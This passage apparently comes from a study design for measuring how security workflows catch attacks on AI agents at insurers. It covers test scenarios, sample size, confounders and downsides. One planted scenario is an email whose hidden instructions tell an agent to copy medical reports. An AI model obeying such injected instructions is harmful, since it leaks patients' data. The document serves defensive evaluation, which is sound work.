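|---|---|
| An unregistered agent doing a harmless task | Days until someone registers or stops it |
| A new agent account with more access than its job needs | Days until someone narrows it |
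| An email with hidden instructions to copy medical reports | Number of fake reports copied, and minutes until someone stops the agent |
| A decoy key used from an unfamiliar address | Minutes until someone cancels the right key |

With ten tests per unit in each three-month period, the study would have 360 tests under usual security and 360 under the workflow. About 90 independent tests in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share of attacks stopped. Tests in the same unit tend to have similar results, so the study would need more than 90, but 360 should leave a reasonable margin.

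If the usual-security units still had accounts as dangerous as the claims assistant's, much of the measured benefit might come from narrowing those accounts' permissions. All 18 units should therefore fix their known dangerous accounts before the study starts. To find out whether linking the three practices adds anything, the researchers would also need units that use all three but keep their records separate.

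Security teams could also distort the results. Analysts who learned to recognise the planted emails in group A might spot them faster in group C, which would make the workflow look less useful than it is. Each insurer could reduce this bias by assigning different analysts to units with and without the workflow. People outside the companies should write the attacks, without seeing the detectors' rules, and change them throughout the year.

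The study should also record the workflow's downsides, including false alerts, staff hours and delays to legitimate work. A unit could stop every planted attack by switching off its agents, so the researchers would need to check that it was still processing claims.

Planted attacks cannot show what a real breach would cost, because a fake medical report does not lead to lawsuits. Insurers could provide data on those costs by asking every cyber insurance customer the same few questions about AI before the policy starts, then publishing the claims that follow and the number of customers who made none.
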